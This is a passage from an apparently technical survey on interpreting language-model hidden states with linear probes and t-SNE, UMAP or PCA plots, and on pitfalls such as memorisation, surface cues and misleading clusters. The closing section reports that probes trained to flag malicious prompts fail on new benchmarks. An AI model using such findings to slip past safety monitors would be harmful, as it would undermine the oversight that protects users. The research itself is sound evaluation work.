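| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform similarly on the real task, but the large network could have reached most of its score by memorising words. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and is the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't fix this. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Probes on the first layer were more accurate than probes on the second (97.2 vs. 96.6) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suspect that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity.

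Recent work often uses a looser version of Hewitt and Liang's control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a control task as random labels assigned to inputs. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly shuffles labels across sequences, using small models trained on formal puzzles. On one puzzle, deciding whether a count is odd or even, real probes scored at least 0.9997 and the controls stayed between 0.498 and 0.502. Shuffling is a good check for leaks between training and test data, but it can't reveal memorisation, because a label drawn afresh for each input is unpredictable on held-out inputs however much the probe memorises. Hewitt and Liang's version works because the same words come up again in the test text. A closer equivalent for prompts would attach a random label to something that recurs, such as the first number in a division, and use that label for every prompt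 with that number. If a probe predicted those labels as well as it predicts faults, its success with faults would be little evidence that the representations encode them.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) extracts parts of speech by prompting the model. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on random labels, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests gave the opposite ranking. The paper therefore questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task always comes from the probe, since the representation may also help with random labels.

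#### The information was in the prompt all along

A more basic objection came from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. If two different sentences never produce the same representations, someone with unlimited computing power could work backwards from the representations to the sentence. The representations then contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does, so a researcher with a perfect probe would learn about language but nothing about the model.

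The argument also applies to faulty prompts. The fault in "What is 12 ÷ 0?" is in its text, so a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the text from the final-token vector and then check the divisor. The theorem does not account for rounding, however. A vector of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers can hold at most 32,768 bits, while an arbitrary string of 10,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000 needs about 172,000. Short prompts need far fewer bits than the vector can hold.

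Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, and they saw no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. They compared BERT, a language model that takes context into account, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector everywhere. For parts of speech, BERT had an estimated advantage in only five of eleven languages. In the others the estimate was zero or negative, which their theory rules out. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data. They also accepted that a representation can make information easier to extract, and called for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

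#### Ease of extraction

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how few bits it takes to send the labels with the help of a probe. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob a first batch of labels uncompressed, using one bit per label if there are two classes. Both of them train the same probe on that batch. Alice then uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, they retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until she has sent all the labels. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make the message shorter.

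Sending the labels for 800 prompts at one bit each takes 800 bits. If a probe learns enough from the first 50 prompts to give each later label a probability of 0.95, each later label takes 0.074 bits and the total is about 106 bits. If a probe for another property needs 400 prompts to reach the same level, the total is about 430 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first property was easier to learn, so its labels take fewer bits to send.

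Message length can distinguish cases with similar accuracy. For ELMo's first layer, a flexible probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real parts of speech and 91.9% on Hewitt and Liang's random labels, but the message length was 96,000 bits for the parts of speech and 515,000 for the random labels. Voita and Titov also found that message length stayed stable across probe sizes, so they didn't have to search for a suitably weak probe.

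*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to a set of permitted predictors. It gives the example of an intercepted encrypted message, which may carry a great deal of information about an opponent's plans in the mathematical sense but be useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. If only linear predictors are permitted, information defined this way is close to what a linear probe estimates. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) limits the amount of data instead of the set of predictors. It finds that when labels are very scarce, a learner can do worse with long vectors such as BERT's than with a much simpler representation.

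For faulty prompts, probe accuracy is better read as a measure of how easily information can be extracted than of how much is present, because the answer to the second question is known and uninteresting. This reading also explains why linear probes deserve special attention. Attention heads and feed-forward networks both begin by multiplying a normalised copy of the hidden state by a matrix, and each row of that matrix computes a weighted sum, as a probe does. The next layer could therefore pick up any property that a linear probe can extract in a single step. Hewitt and Liang's concern still applies, though less strongly, since even their linear probe got 71.2% on random labels.

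### When a probe fails

A linear probe may fail to beat its baseline for several reasons, and the absence of the property is only one of them.

The property may be stored in a form that no weighted sum of coordinates can extract. Suppose each prompt states twice whether a shop is open, and two coordinates record the first and second statements as +1 or −1. Consistent prompts lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and contradictory ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero, and no straight line classifies more than three of the four points correctly. A probe with one hidden layer can separate the classes. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes such cases as high in total information and low in usable information. A linear probe would work if the model had compared the two statements and stored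 the result as a third coordinate. A linear probe that detects contradictions can therefore reveal more about the model's processing than one that detects division by zero, where the presence of one digit may be enough.

When a linear probe does badly, researchers often try a non-linear one. In Hewitt and Liang's tests on grammatical links between words, a small neural network scored 92.3% and the simpler probe 89.0%, though the network was also much better at memorising. In *Refit the Probe*, the non-linear probe recovered nothing extra in the models where the linear one had done badly. In one case it scored 0.525, against 0.560 for the linear probe. The paper concludes that using only linear probes had not caused the weak result. When a non-linear probe succeeds where a linear one failed, the result needs careful interpretation, because a strong enough probe may be computing the answer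 itself from traces of the prompt's text.

The property may also be represented at another token or layer, or the study may be too small. Ten faulty prompts in the test set are too few to distinguish an AUC of 0.5 from one of 0.6. Too strong a penalty or careless labels will also hide a weak signal.

A positive control helps to check whether a probe failed because the procedure was broken. The researcher runs the same procedure on a property that the hidden states almost certainly contain. Kazei's probes for whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended reached 98.2%. The probe for correct answers to obscure questions scored 80.5%, against 83.0% for a baseline that used only features of the question's text. The first result makes a broken procedure an unlikely explanation for the second, but the second test had 153 questions, compared with 784 in the first, so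 it could still have missed a small signal.

### What decodability licenses

If a linear probe can decode a property from the representation at a given layer and token, a later component of the model could extract it with a linear map too. This doesn't show that any component does, because one whose weights are orthogonal to the property's direction doesn't respond to it.

Two probes with similar accuracy can have very different effects when their directions are used to steer the model. Kazei fitted one probe to Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states just before the final normalisation step and another just after it. The probes distinguished upcoming refusals from wrong answers with accuracies of 88.9% and 89.4%. When Kazei steered the model on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, the reply opened like a refusal in 41% of cases with the first probe's direction and 92% with the second's.

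## What two-dimensional plots show and hide

A linear probe reduces a hidden state of thousands of numbers to one score. A two-dimensional plot reduces it to a position on the page, which the reader interprets by eye. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP compute these positions without using the labels, which researchers add afterwards as colours, for example red for faulty prompts and blue for sound ones. A plot therefore can't overfit the labels as a probe can. But two numbers keep very little of the information in a 2,048-number vector, and which information they keep depends on the method.

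### PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance

PCA, short for principal component analysis, first subtracts the average hidden state m from every hidden state h. It then finds the unit vector u₁ along which the results vary most, and the unit vector u₂ along which they vary most among all directions at right angles to u₁. A prompt's position on the plot is

horizontal = (h − m) · u₁

vertical = (h − m) · u₂

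Both coordinates in a PCA plot are weighted sums, like a probe's score, but PCA chooses its weights from the variance alone, without the labels used to train a probe. If the representations vary more with a prompt's topic than with whether it is faulty, the plot will mainly show differences in topic.

Suppose hidden states have just three coordinates. The first two record what a prompt is about, and have variances of 100 and 50. The third records the fault, averaging +1 for faulty prompts and −1 for sound ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. If the groups are of equal size, the third coordinate's variance is 1² + 0.3² = 1.09, so PCA picks the two topic axes. The plot accounts for 150/151.09 of the variance, or 99.3%, but shows a single cloud with the two colours mixed throughout. A probe that reads the third coordinate, with a cut-off at 0, misclassifies only prompts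 that lie more than 3.33 standard deviations from their group's average in the wrong direction, which is about 4 in 10,000.

The two groups would have to be more than 14 units apart, instead of 2, for the fault axis to displace the second topic axis. So a PCA plot with no visible split is not evidence against linear decodability, even if it accounts for nearly all of the variance. Real hidden states may well resemble this example. Du and Hu's direction separated faulty from sound prompts better after they removed the 100 directions in which sound prompts vary most, and a PCA plot would mostly show directions like those.

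A split in a PCA plot is much better evidence than the lack of one. If a straight line separates the colours in the plot, a hyperplane separates the same hidden states in the full space, because both plot coordinates are weighted sums of the hidden state's entries. The split is also unlikely to be an accident. A hyperplane in thousands of dimensions can separate 800 prompts whatever their labels, but a line in a plane lacks that flexibility. The split could still reflect topic or format instead of the fault.

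Researchers who want to see what a probe detects can plot its score against the first PCA coordinate. The plot should include only held-out prompts, for the same reason that a probe's reported score should come from them.

### How t-SNE places the points

PCA preserves large distances better than small ones. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (Van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-SNE, which is designed mainly to keep prompts that are close neighbours in the full space close together in the plot.

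The method starts by giving each prompt i a set of neighbour probabilities. If d(i, j) is the distance between the hidden states of prompts i and j, then

p(j | i) = exp(−d(i, j)² / 2σᵢ²) / sum over all k ≠ i of exp(−d(i, k)² / 2σᵢ²)

If three other prompts are at distances 1, 2 and 3, and σᵢ = 1, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. A larger σᵢ would make the probabilities more equal.

Researchers set σᵢ indirectly by choosing a perplexity, and a search finds the σᵢ that produces it for each prompt. The perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy of these probabilities in bits, and it works as an effective number of neighbours. It is 10 if the probability is split evenly among ten other prompts, and about 1.7 in the example above. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values. Since every prompt has its own σᵢ, neighbourhoods are narrower where prompts are more crowded.

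Next, t-SNE averages the two directions to get one value per pair:

p(i, j) = [p(j | i) + p(i | j)] / 2n

where n is the number of prompts. It then defines a similar quantity for positions on the page. If r(i, j) is the distance between two points there,

q(i, j) = [1 / (1 + r(i, j)²)] / sum over all pairs of 1 / (1 + r²)

This formula is a Student t-distribution, which gives the method its "t". It falls off much more slowly with distance than the bell curve in the first step, and van der Maaten and Hinton chose it to reduce what they call the crowding problem. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4. A plane therefore has too little room for points at moderate distances, so they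 pile up in the middle.

The slow fall-off lets these points move outwards. If we ignore the sums in the denominators, a pair with a similarity of 0.01 would be 2.1 units apart under the bell curve exp(−r²) but about 10 units apart under the t-distribution. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 would only go from 0.32 to 0.33 units apart. Some of the white space between clusters on a t-SNE plot therefore comes from the t-distribution.

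Finally, t-SNE moves the points to make the q values match the p values. It does so by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

sum over all pairs of p(i, j) × log [p(i, j) / q(i, j)]

The penalty is larger for plotting close neighbours far apart than for plotting distant prompts close together. The points start at random positions near the centre and move in many small steps, attracting or repelling each other according to the mismatch between p and q. Van der Maaten and Hinton also multiplied all the p values by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps. This is called early exaggeration, and it pulls neighbours into tight clumps that can still move past one another. The process can get stuck in an arrangement that isn't the best, so a different random start can produce a different plot.

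Standard t-SNE gives a position for each prompt in the dataset but no formula for placing a new one, so a researcher can't test the plot on held-out data as they would a probe.

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on artificial data with known structure. They drew 500 points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, which has no clusters. The plot showed dramatic clumps at perplexity 2 and an even spread at perplexity 30. When one of two clusters was ten times as spread out as the other, both appeared about the same size, because t-SNE adjusts the neighborhood width σᵢ around each point to the local density. The distances between clusters were also unreliable. With three clusters of 50 points each, perplexity 50 correctly showed that two were much closer to each other than to the third, but with 200 points each, no perplexity they tried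 showed this.

*Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) plots hidden states from three sizes of GPT-2 at perplexity 3, coloured by task, and treats the largest model's tighter and better-separated clusters as a sign of clearer structure. Probe accuracy also supports this conclusion. At such a low perplexity, a match between colours and clusters is still informative, but the tightness of the clusters and the width of the gaps between them mean very little.

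### What UMAP does differently

UMAP builds a weighted graph of neighbours and arranges the points on the page so that they form a similar graph, as *UMAP* (2018) describes. *Dimensionality Reduction using Elastic Measures* (2022) gives the weight of a link as exp(−(d − ρ)/σ), where d is the distance to a neighbour and ρ the distance to the nearest one, so the nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1. UMAP does not normalise these weights into probabilities, and for each attraction it applies repulsion from only a few randomly chosen points, as *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (2020) explains. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) derives what this sampled version minimises and finds that it reproduces which points are linked but not the weights of the links. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) traces the more compact clusters on UMAP plots to the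 same sampling scheme, so if hidden states form tighter clusters under UMAP than under t-SNE, the difference comes from UMAP.

### When t-SNE is certain to show clusters

The best theoretical support for t-SNE comes from two proofs that it displays clusters when the data contain them. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably*, analysed the early exaggeration phase. They define a cluster as a group of points in which every pair has a high enough similarity p(i, j). With suitable settings, each cluster shrinks at an exponential rate into a small ball in the plot. Two clusters could overlap, but random starting positions make this very unlikely.

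They also showed that t-SNE in this phase behaves like spectral clustering, an older way of finding groups from a table of similarities. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems. With default settings, a random start left even a simple line in three-dimensional space tangled in the plot, because pieces of the line interlocked early and never separated.

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that the clusters also stay apart. Their theorem requires the distances within each cluster to be nearly equal, and the distances between clusters to be somewhat larger. For round Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, each with a radius of about d^(1/2), the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart. With d = 4,096, that is a radius of 64 and a distance of 8, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.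 PCA often can't show such clusters. In one of their illustrations, ten clusters with centres half a radius apart merge into a single cloud under PCA, while t-SNE separates them.

Real data seldom meet the conditions. In *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) checked the assumptions of both proofs on several datasets with clear clusters and found violations in every one. On a standard set of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs within a cluster failed Linderman and Steinerberger's condition. Yang and colleagues also collected five real datasets, from fields such as forestry and particle physics, where the table of similarities has obvious blocks but the t-SNE plot shows no major clusters. Perplexities from 10 to 150 didn't help on the three smallest. Better optimisation didn't help either, since another method's plots showed the clusters clearly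 but scored worse on the measure that t-SNE optimises. A t-SNE plot without clusters is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states have none.

Both proofs also start from clustered data and end with a claim about the plot. Someone looking at a plot of hidden states has to reason in the other direction, inferring clusters in the hidden states from clumps in the plot.

### The same plot from data with almost no clustering

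That inference needs a measure of clustering that does not depend on the plot. The silhouette score is a common one. For a single point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score of a dataset is the average over all its points. It is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 when points are about as near to another group as to their own. A negative score means that points tend to be closer to another group.

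Suppose all squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 9 across clusters. The distances are then 1 and 3, and the silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. If we add 1,000 to every squared distance, the score almost vanishes:

| | Original data | After adding 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a cluster | 1 | 1,001 |
| Squared distance across clusters | 9 | 1,009 |
| Distance across ÷ distance within | 3 | 1.004 |
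| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.004 |

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that t-SNE draws the same plot for both datasets. The reason is a property of exponentials. Adding a constant C to a squared distance gives

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The first factor on the right is the same for every neighbour j of prompt i. It multiplies the numerator of p(j | i) and every term in the denominator, so it cancels. The probabilities are unchanged for any σᵢ, so the perplexity search finds the same σᵢ as before. t-SNE uses the data only to compute these probabilities, so the same random start produces the same plot.

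Adding one coordinate per prompt produces points with the new distances. Each prompt has the value √500 (about 22.4) in its own new coordinate and 0 in the other new ones. Any two prompts then differ by √500 in two of the new coordinates, which adds 500 + 500 = 1,000 to their squared distance.

This construction leaves the original coordinates unchanged. If a linear probe could separate the two clusters before, the same probe with zero weight on the new coordinates separates them equally well afterwards. The data are then almost unclustered by distance but perfectly separable by a hyperplane, so a low silhouette score doesn't contradict a high AUC. Similarly, in the three-coordinate PCA example, the average squared distance is 300.2 between prompts of the same kind and 304.2 between a faulty prompt and a sound one. The difference is only about 1%, yet the probe is almost never wrong.

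Bergam and colleagues prove more generally that for any dataset with a defined silhouette score, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another dataset that has that fraction of the original's score and the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. They demonstrated this with measurements of 2,638 cells, building an "impostor" dataset that had far weaker clustering but whose t-SNE plot was essentially indistinguishable from the original's.

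The impostor dataset keeps the order of the distances, so every point has the same nearest neighbours as in the original data. The clumps in the plot therefore reflect something real about which points are closest to which. But the plot can't show whether points in a clump are much closer to each other than to the rest, or only slightly closer.

When all distances are nearly equal, as they often are in high dimensions, tiny differences can determine the whole plot. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at exactly equal distances and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. t-SNE produced very different plots depending on which changes they chose.

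Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE, as van der Maaten and Hinton did when they reduced their data to 30 dimensions. PCA breaks the exact cancellation, but Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar plots from datasets with very different silhouette scores. PCA can also discard a fault that lies along a direction of low variance. UMAP has a weakness related to t-SNE's. Its link weights depend on d − ρ, so they stay the same if every distance (rather than every squared distance) grows by the same amount. On the impostor cell data, the UMAP plot also kept its clusters, though their positions changed.

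The cancellation can also be useful, because random noise in many coordinates adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE partly filters that amount out. As Bergam and colleagues increased the dimension of two Gaussian clusters from 250 to 4,000, the distances between points became more alike, but the t-SNE plots hardly changed.

### One extra point, and points far from the rest

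Adding one point to a dataset can hide clusters that t-SNE would otherwise show. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and both t-SNE and PCA showed the two groups. They then added one point at the average of the 400. The PCA plot hardly changed, but the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot.

This happens because, in high dimensions, two random points at a distance R from the average lie in nearly perpendicular directions from it, so they are about 1.4R apart. The added point is only R from each of them, which makes it the nearest neighbour of almost every point in the dataset. It therefore takes up a large share of their neighbour probabilities, which weakens the links within clusters. This share grows as the perplexity falls. Bergam and colleagues prove that, at perplexity 1, one such point can make a dataset with a silhouette score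 of 0.42 indistinguishable from one with a score of 0. A single point affected UMAP less, but several could still change its clusters considerably.

They ran a similar test on vectors that a language model had computed for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points between the clusters could halve the silhouette score of the articles on the plot. Adding 1,100 points far away from the articles did not have this effect, because t-SNE absorbed them into the existing layout.

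This tolerance for distant points is a weakness when the researcher is looking for outliers. Bergam and colleagues prove that no finished t-SNE plot of a large dataset can show a point separated from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest, however extreme the point is in the data. In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times the diameter. The averaging step causes this by guaranteeing every point a total p of at least 1/(2n), so that other points pull in even the most remote one. Van der Maaten and Hinton included the step to keep the positions of outliers from being arbitrary.

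In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the frauds from the legitimate transactions, while t-SNE mixed them together. A researcher who uses t-SNE to plot a few badly damaged prompts among thousands of ordinary ones could have the same problem, so it would help to look at a PCA plot as well.

### Plots beside classifiers

In *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022) compared t-SNE plots with classifiers on the same vectors. They trained small neural networks with one hidden layer on sentence representations from the language models BERT and GPT-2 to detect whether a sentence was ambiguous, complex or ungrammatical. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on weighted word counts alone.

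They then compared t-SNE plots of the BERT vectors for ambiguity and complexity with the classifier results. Some plots showed clear clusters where the classifier was accurate. Others showed no clusters, in some cases where the classifier was accurate and in others where it was poor. A missing cluster therefore didn't tell them whether the vectors contained the property, and they recommend training a probe before looking at a plot.

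A t-SNE plot can sometimes reveal structure that a linear probe misses. Bhattacharya and colleagues regard the remaining combination, clear clusters with an inaccurate classifier, as impossible if the classifier is properly trained, but this is too strong for linear probes. In the earlier example of the shop, contradictory prompts occupy two opposite corners of a square and consistent prompts occupy the other two. If the points at each corner formed a tight group, t-SNE could show four clumps, each of a single colour, although no linear probe could separate the two classes. Arora and colleagues prove that when two round clouds have the same centre but different spreads, t-SNE makes the tighter one visible as a cluster. A linear probe would have an AUC of 0.5 on these clouds, because they have the same average in every direction.

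The most worrying result from Bhattacharya and colleagues is that selecting data can make clusters appear in a plot. On one set of BERT vectors, probes for ambiguous sentences reached only 58% accuracy, below the word-count baseline's 66%, and the t-SNE plot showed no clusters. Bhattacharya and colleagues then found the two sentences of opposite classes that were farthest apart. They kept half of the sentences, choosing from each class those nearest to that class's member of the pair or farthest from the other member. The new plot showed an ambiguous and an unambiguous cluster, which would not have appeared if they had selected half of the sentences at random.

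A researcher could do a milder version of this by accident, for example by dropping prompts where the fault is debatable, or by keeping only those where the model clearly answered or clearly abstained. Either choice could remove the points between two groups and leave a gap that wouldn't appear if all the prompts were plotted.

### Can a plot confirm a probe?

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) uses t-SNE to support the results of a linear probe. Aiersilan gives three chat models questions with prewritten answers, half of them false, and records the hidden state at the last token of each answer. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt people into common errors, a linear probe on layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B reaches an AUC of 0.915, and a small neural network reaches 0.925. The t-SNE plot of that layer shows a true and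 a false cluster with a thin margin between them. Aiersilan says the plot confirms "a genuine geometric separation" rather than an artefact of the linear classifier.

The plot provides some independent support but adds little to the AUC of 0.915. t-SNE doesn't use the labels, so the match between clusters and colours can't come from overfitting them. But the AUC was measured on held-out data, which already made overfitting unlikely. The plot's support is weaker still because Aiersilan chose the layer where the probes did best and reports only one perplexity, 30.

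The plot can't confirm "geometric separation" if the term means that the two groups are far apart in the hidden states. Bergam and colleagues' theorem implies that datasets with almost no separation by distance could have produced the same picture. The classifiers misclassified about one held-out answer in five or six (accuracy was 81% for the linear probe and 83% for the neural network), so a plot that shows a much cleaner split has probably exaggerated the gap.

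Aiersilan also measured separation directly, by dividing the distance between the two class averages by the average spread within the classes. This ratio is better evidence than a plot because it uses the full hidden states. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, both the ratio and probe performance are highest at layer 19. But the layer with the highest ratio is often not the one where a probe works best. In 6 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the ratio is highest at the embedding layer, before the model has processed anything, while linear probes reach AUCs of 0.904 to 0.998 at layers 14 to 20. Plots of the embedding layer show heavily overlapping clouds, and Aiersilan attributes the high ratio there to the identity of the last word.

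The study also includes PCA plots, on the grounds that PCA is linear and therefore shows the structure a linear probe can use. This does not hold in general, because a probe can use all 3,584 of Qwen's coordinates, while PCA keeps only two directions, chosen without the labels. In the worked example with two topic axes, the plot and the probe give completely different results. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen on TruthfulQA, however, the PCA plots visibly separate the two classes. Since visible separation under PCA implies linear separation in the full space, these plots support Aiersilan's claim better than the t-SNE plots do.

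### Checks for a plot of hidden states

A t-SNE or UMAP plot is more convincing if its structure persists when the random start and the settings change. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted loop. At perplexity 2, two runs produced a circle and three broke the loop in different places. At perplexity 50, all five gave the same picture apart from its orientation. A study of faulty prompts could show a grid of plots, for example with five random starts at each perplexity of 5, 15, 30 and 50, as long as the number of prompts is much larger than the highest perplexity.

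*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) reports that UMAP plots of GPT-2's hidden states were very stable across repeated runs, while those of a LLaMA model contained outliers that the paper couldn't fully explain. In the samples it examined, the outliers belonged to punctuation and formatting tokens, and within each sample they appeared in only one layer. The final token is often a punctuation or formatting token, so an isolated group on a UMAP plot may be unrelated to the fault.

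Van der Maaten and Hinton considered it fairly harmless to run the method several times and pick the best plot, because the aim is to see structure in the data being plotted. That is reasonable for exploration, but when the plot serves as evidence that faulty prompts differ from sound ones, picking the clearest of twenty plots makes the difference look larger than it is, much as picking the best of 29 layers inflates a probe's result.

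Scores computed from the original hidden states show whether the plot is faithful. Trustworthiness measures the extent to which neighbours in the plot are also neighbours in the full space. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) computed it for UMAP plots with 3 to 12 neighbours at every layer of three models and kept the setting with the highest value, which is more principled than picking the best-looking plot. But trustworthiness depends only on the order of distances, so unlike the silhouette score, it can't distinguish Bergam and colleagues' impostor from the original data. A researcher should compute the silhouette score on the hidden states, not on the plotted points, and compare it with scores for randomly shuffled labels, since even 0.004 may be well above chance. The researcher should also report a held-out probe score, because the silhouette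 score can miss a difference that a probe detects easily.

Colours strongly influence what people see in a plot, so it helps to hide them at first. Someone who doesn't know the labels marks the clusters on a grey plot, and ideally a second person does the same separately. Arora and colleagues give an example in which a viewer who knows there are three clusters could still draw the boundaries in two equally valid ways. The researcher then reveals the labels and counts the faulty and sound prompts in each marked cluster. The clusters may turn out to follow some other property, such as prompt length or question category.

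Plots of null cases, in which there is nothing to find, show how much structure the method produces by itself. One option is to plot random vectors with the same mean and variances as the real hidden states, using the same settings. Any clumps in that plot come from the method, like the ones Wattenberg and colleagues saw at perplexity 2. Another is to keep the plot and shuffle the colours among its points, which shows how often one colour dominates a region by chance.

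Neither of these would expose a split caused by wording or format. To check for one, a researcher can plot two sets of sound prompts that use different templates. If they separate as cleanly as the faulty and sound prompts did, a gap of that size is not evidence that the model registers the fault.

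## Surface cues that can pass for error detection

A surface cue is a feature of the prompt, such as its length, wording or format, that correlates with the label but is not the property under study. Surface cues arise whenever the faulty prompts differ from the sound ones in something besides the fault. For example, if the sound prompts come from a published dataset and a researcher wrote the faulty ones, the two groups will probably also differ in vocabulary, punctuation and length. The hidden states reflect these differences, so a probe can separate the groups on held-out data even if the model does not represent the fault, and the groups will often look separate in a plot too.

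Even carefully built datasets contain such cues. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, trained a classifier to predict whether a document contains the answer to a question, but showed it only the question. It still did clearly better than always giving the most common label:

| Question set | Most common label | Classifier that sees only the question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 58.9% | 72.7% |
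| TyDi QA (questions in 11 languages) | 58.2% | 70.2% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.0% | 63.0% |

To see why some cases were easy to identify, Asai and Choi looked at 50 of them from Natural Questions. About a third were too vague or were not really questions, and 13% contained telltale phrases such as "which of the following". Others asked for lists, such as the "top 10 air defense systems in the world", which a single paragraph rarely contains. A probe trained on these data could succeed by recognising types of question, even if the model's representations held no trace of a comparison between the question and the document.

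SQuAD 2.0 has weaker cues because Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) tried to avoid them. In *Know What You Don't Know*, they had crowdworkers write unanswerable questions that looked like answerable ones. Even so, the fair baseline for a probe on that test is about 63% accuracy, not 50%.

### A perfect probe for reasoning type

In some studies the cue matches the label exactly. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues describe one in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, where they tested whether the model Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently. They took 250 tasks of each type, 750 in total, from three benchmarks:

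| Type of reasoning | Benchmark | Task | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0 | Logic questions about a passage | 4 |
| Induction | ARC-Challenge | Science questions | 4 |
| Abduction | αNLI | Choosing the best explanation of two observations | 2 |

They put every task into the same prompt template and read the hidden states at the last input token. The probe's accuracy was near chance (33.3%) in the early layers and reached 100% at layer 32 of 40. A UMAP plot of that layer showed three cleanly separated clusters. The result was unlikely to be due to chance, with a p-value below 0.0002 in a test with 5,000 random reshufflings of the labels.

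Each type of reasoning came from a single benchmark, so "deduction" and "LogiQA" label exactly the same tasks, and a probe for the benchmark necessarily scored 100% too. When Sahoo and colleagues kept only the two benchmarks with four answer options, the probe remained nearly perfect, so it did not depend on the number of options. It could have used the type of reasoning, the subject matter, the vocabulary or the presence of a passage.

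They then tried to measure how much of the separation came from format. They used regression to predict the hidden states from each task's benchmark, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted these predictions from the hidden states and trained a new probe on the residuals. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, and they concluded that format explained the separation entirely.

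That conclusion doesn't follow, because accuracy would have fallen to chance whether or not the model represents types of reasoning. One of the features they removed, the benchmark, was equivalent to the label. For each task, the regression predicts roughly the average hidden state of the tasks in its benchmark. Subtracting that prediction leaves three groups with nearly the same average in every coordinate, so logistic regression can't lower its training loss below what it gets with all weights at zero. If one coordinate recorded the type of reasoning perfectly, with 1 for deduction, 2 for induction and 3 for abduction, the regression would predict 1, 2 and 3, and the remainder would be 0 for every task.

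Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the benchmark may also remove genuine signal. They left for future work a milder version that would remove only option count and response length. Another of their figures looks wrong. They report that a classifier given only the number of options was right 33.3% of the time, but labeling every two-option task "abduction" and every four-option task "deduction" would get 500 of the 750 right, or 67%.

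Their remaining evidence is weak. They compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and it was closest to the description of the intended type in 42.5% of cases, slightly above chance. They also steered the model from one type towards another on up to 15 tasks it had got wrong. It then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% when steered in random directions. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one. With so few tasks, this test could easily have missed a real effect.

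When each type of prompt comes from its own benchmark, no analysis of those hidden states can show whether a probe detects the type or the benchmark. The same problem arises when a study takes all its sound prompts from one source and all its faulty ones from another. Fixing it requires new data, with both sound and faulty prompts from each source.

### Probes for malicious prompts

New data can show which of two explanations is right. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used new data to examine probes that detect malicious requests. They trained linear classifiers on the last token's hidden state in the last layer of models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The harmless prompts came from general collections of instructions and questions, and the malicious ones from safety benchmarks.

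The probes were above 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but between 0% and 43% accurate on malicious prompts from two new benchmarks. On a new set of harmless prompts, their accuracy was 79% to 95%.

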